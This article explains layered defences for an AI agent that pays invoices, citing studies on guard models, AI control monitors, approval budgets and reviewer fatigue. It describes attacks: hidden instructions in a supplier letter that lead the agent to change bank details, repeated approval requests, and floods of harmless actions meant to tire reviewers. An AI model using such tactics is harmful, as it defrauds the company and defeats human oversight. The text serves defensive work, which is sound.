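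Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around an old, weakly protected chat model and tried to make it produce harmful text, testing the safeguards both individually and together. Without the strongest safeguard, a separate guard model, attacks on the remaining six succeeded 57% of the time. Results from testing those six individually had implied a rate of 47%, and the best of them alone let 65% of attacks through. All seven together cut the rate to 2%, but the guard model alone cut it to 3%, so the other six added little to it against this attack. A different attack got past the guard model 19% of the time, so relying on it alone would be risky.

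*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) studies the arrangement closest to the invoice company's, though largely in simulation. It combines prompt-based defences, human approval and a monitor, which is ordinary software that allows only the tools and targets the user's task requires. In the table, the attacker fully controls the model and keeps trying.

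| Layers present | Attacks with a severe action | Average harm (0–10) | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10.0 | 100% |
| Prompt-based defences with a detector | 100% | 10.0 | 96% |
| Human approval without the monitor | 100% | 10.0 | 99% |
| Monitor only | 0% | 0.7 | 98% |
| Monitor and prompt-based defences | 0% | 0.7 | 93% |
| Monitor, and human approval of severe actions | 0% | 0.7 | 97% |
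| Same, plus approval of minor actions after untrusted input | 0% | 0.3 | 97% |

The prompt-based defences fail here by assumption, since a model under the attacker's control ignores them. Human approval of severe actions added no protection, because the monitor had already blocked them all. Human review helped only when it covered minor actions that the monitor allowed, such as writing a false report, and that the agent took after reading outside material.

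Aljumaily and colleagues also tested the monitor with two real open models. The models attempted the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of attacks, and the monitor let through 1.3% and 7.7%. This is evidence that the monitor helps, although the attacks didn't adapt. The figures for human reviewers are still assumed. One assumption is that a fresh reviewer catches 90% of bad requests, which is generous compared with the 17% that Anthropic's testers caught early in their sessions.

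Even that reviewer fails without the monitor, because an attacker can keep asking. If each request has a 10% chance of approval, the probability that at least one of 25 is approved is $1 - 0.9^{25} = 93\%$. Aljumaily and colleagues therefore propose an approval budget, after which the software refuses all further requests in that task. A budget of three requests would lower the probability to 27%.

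### A reviewer's limited capacity

Sending a doubtful action to a person stops it only if the person rejects it. One of Yang's judges missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if every referral to a human counts as a catch, and 9.8% if none does. If the human caught 14% of the referred actions, as Anthropic's testers did, the combined miss rate would be 8.7%, and most of the judge's apparent advantage would disappear.

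Referring more actions can also make the reviewer worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions of a coding agent, many of them chosen to be difficult. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. A language model gave most of the unclear actions a risk score, and the system sent every action above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's reliability after $\ell$ reviews is

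$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr)$$

where $C$ is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and then loses two percentage points with each further one. After 45 reviews reliability is 60%, and from 65 onwards it stays at 20%.

| Capacity | Best share to refer | Danger that passes at that share | Danger that passes if everything is referred |
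|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, the best policy refers 80 of the 125 actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones still run. Referring all 125 raises this to 57%, because harmless requests use up the reviewer's attention before some of the dangerous ones arrive.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve and didn't fit it to real people, and the labels are one author's judgement. As Turan says, the result follows largely from the assumptions. The assumption that a fresh reviewer never errs is optimistic, and the assumption that a reviewer never recovers after a break is pessimistic.

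The order of the requests also matters. If the reviewer saw the riskiest actions first, referring the rest afterwards would do no harm in this model, because even a tired reviewer catches 20% of what would otherwise run unchecked. An agent usually can't wait for its requests to be sorted, but an accounts department that pays invoices once a day can, and it could put payments to new accounts at the top of the clerk's list.

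In the same model, an attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue, for example by sending 50 harmless actions before the harmful one. If the system refers 88% of them, the reviewer has done 44 reviews, 19 over capacity, and approves the harmful action about 40% of the time. If it refers only 26%, the reviewer has done 13 and is still reliable. The attacker then needs about 100 harmless actions before the attack starts to work.

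### Sorting actions by harm and reversibility

If human reviewers have limited attention, the company has to choose which actions they review. The agent's confidence is a poor guide because a forger can raise it. An action's potential harm and reversibility are harder to fake. Anthropic graded real sessions on a scale of this kind, where overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

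For the invoice company, the sorting might look like this:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Minimum check |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a supplier | Nothing to undo | 0: none |
| Pay up to €5,000 to an account on file | Often, by asking the supplier for a refund | 1: automatic checks |
| Pay more than €5,000 to an account on file | Often, but more is at stake | 2: a clerk's approval |
| Pay a new account, or change a supplier's bank details | Rarely | 3: confirmation by phone |

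Each level includes the checks below it. The score can still be useful if it only ever adds caution:

$$\text{check required} = \max(\text{level set by the action},\ \text{level set by the score})$$

Suppose a score below 95% on any payment sets level 2, and a higher score sets level 0. A €300 payment to a known account with a score of 80% then goes to a clerk instead of running after automatic checks. The doctored invoice scores 99%, but the account is new, so the required level is still 3 and the forger gains nothing by raising the score further. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) also combines several checks by letting the strictest verdict decide.

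An attacker can still lower the scores of genuine invoices and flood the clerk with them. Under this rule the invoices wait for the clerk, so the attack delays payments but doesn't cause mistaken ones. That holds only if an unanswered request expires without triggering a payment. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to someone else or the software blocks the action.

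AWS also says that ordinary rules should decide the level, with a language model at most as an extra input. A line in the invoice that describes the new account as a routine correction could mislead a model that reads it. In its baseline, AWS asks for a reviewer even for low-risk changes, which is stricter than the table. This could produce a great many review requests, and the evidence on fatigue is a reason to avoid them where automatic checks are enough.

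Sorting actions by harm alone can still assign human reviewers where they add little. In Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation, reviewers of severe actions only repeated the monitor's work. The level of review should therefore also depend on where the details of the action came from. A payee taken from an outside document deserves more suspicion than one from the company's own records.

Layered defences take time and produce false alarms. Four independent layers that each stop 5% of harmless actions would together stop $1 - 0.95^4 = 19\%$. The real rate can be higher than an estimate based on testing each layer separately. Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards refused 83% of harmless prompts when used together, although only 60% were refused by at least one safeguard when each was tested separately.

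The expensive checks apply to few actions. Suppose the company makes 1,000 payments a month and 10 of them go to new accounts. At ten minutes per phone call, confirming those 10 takes under two hours a month. If a call costs €5 and catches nearly every fraud, it is worth making for a €4,200 payment whenever the chance of fraud is above about 0.12%. A payment to a known account needs only a lookup, which takes no staff time and rarely stops a genuine invoice.

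The objection is stronger for an agent that does something irreversible every few minutes. If a tenth of its 10,000 actions needed human confirmation, the reviewer would get 1,000 requests and would soon stop reading them. It is often better to make the actions reversible, for example by making a backup before each deletion or holding payments for a day.

### The doctored invoice, layer by layer

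The invoice asks for €4,200 to the account ending in 4471, and the agent is 99% confident.

The spending rule doesn't stop this payment because the amount is below the €50,000 limit, but it caps the loss on each invoice if every other layer fails. A second limit of €10,000 a day on payments to new accounts would also limit losses from a series of invoices, since only two of this size could be paid in a day.

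The payee check finds that the account on the invoice differs from the one in the supplier records. It stops the payment even if the agent, the checker and the clerk all believe the invoice. To get past this check, the fraudster would first have to get the records changed, perhaps by sending a letter about a new bank account.

Suppose hidden instructions in the supplier's letter lead the agent to try to change the supplier's details when its task is to pay this week's invoices. An **action checker** that is given the user's request and the proposed action can detect that nobody asked for the change. It can help even if the payee check has a gap, such as a payment tool it doesn't cover. But if a clerk has asked the agent to process the supplier's letters, the change looks authorised, and the checker will probably allow it.

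Before the new account becomes active, a clerk confirms the change through a separate channel by phoning the supplier on the number already on file. The clerk sees the old and new account numbers but not the agent's score. The supplier knows nothing about a new account, so the change doesn't go through. The call can stop the fraud even if the letter has fooled every program and the clerk. It fails if the clerk dials the number on the letter, or if the fraudster has already replaced the number on file.

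That last possibility is a shared failure, and it can account for most of the fraud that succeeds. Suppose that 5% of fraud attempts get past the payee check, half of those get past the action checker, and a phone call misses 1% of those that remain. Then 0.025% of attempts succeed, or one in 4,000. But if fraudsters who get the account number changed also get the phone number changed a fifth of the time, the call misses about 21%, and one attempt in 190 succeeds. Keeping the phone numbers in a system that the agent can't edit would help more here than adding another model.

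If the payment goes out anyway, a clerk who checks each day's payments to new accounts against the audit log can find it the next morning, while the bank may still be able to recall the money. The clerk can then search the log for the account ending in 4471 and for the sender's address to find any other invoices from the same fraudster before the company pays them.
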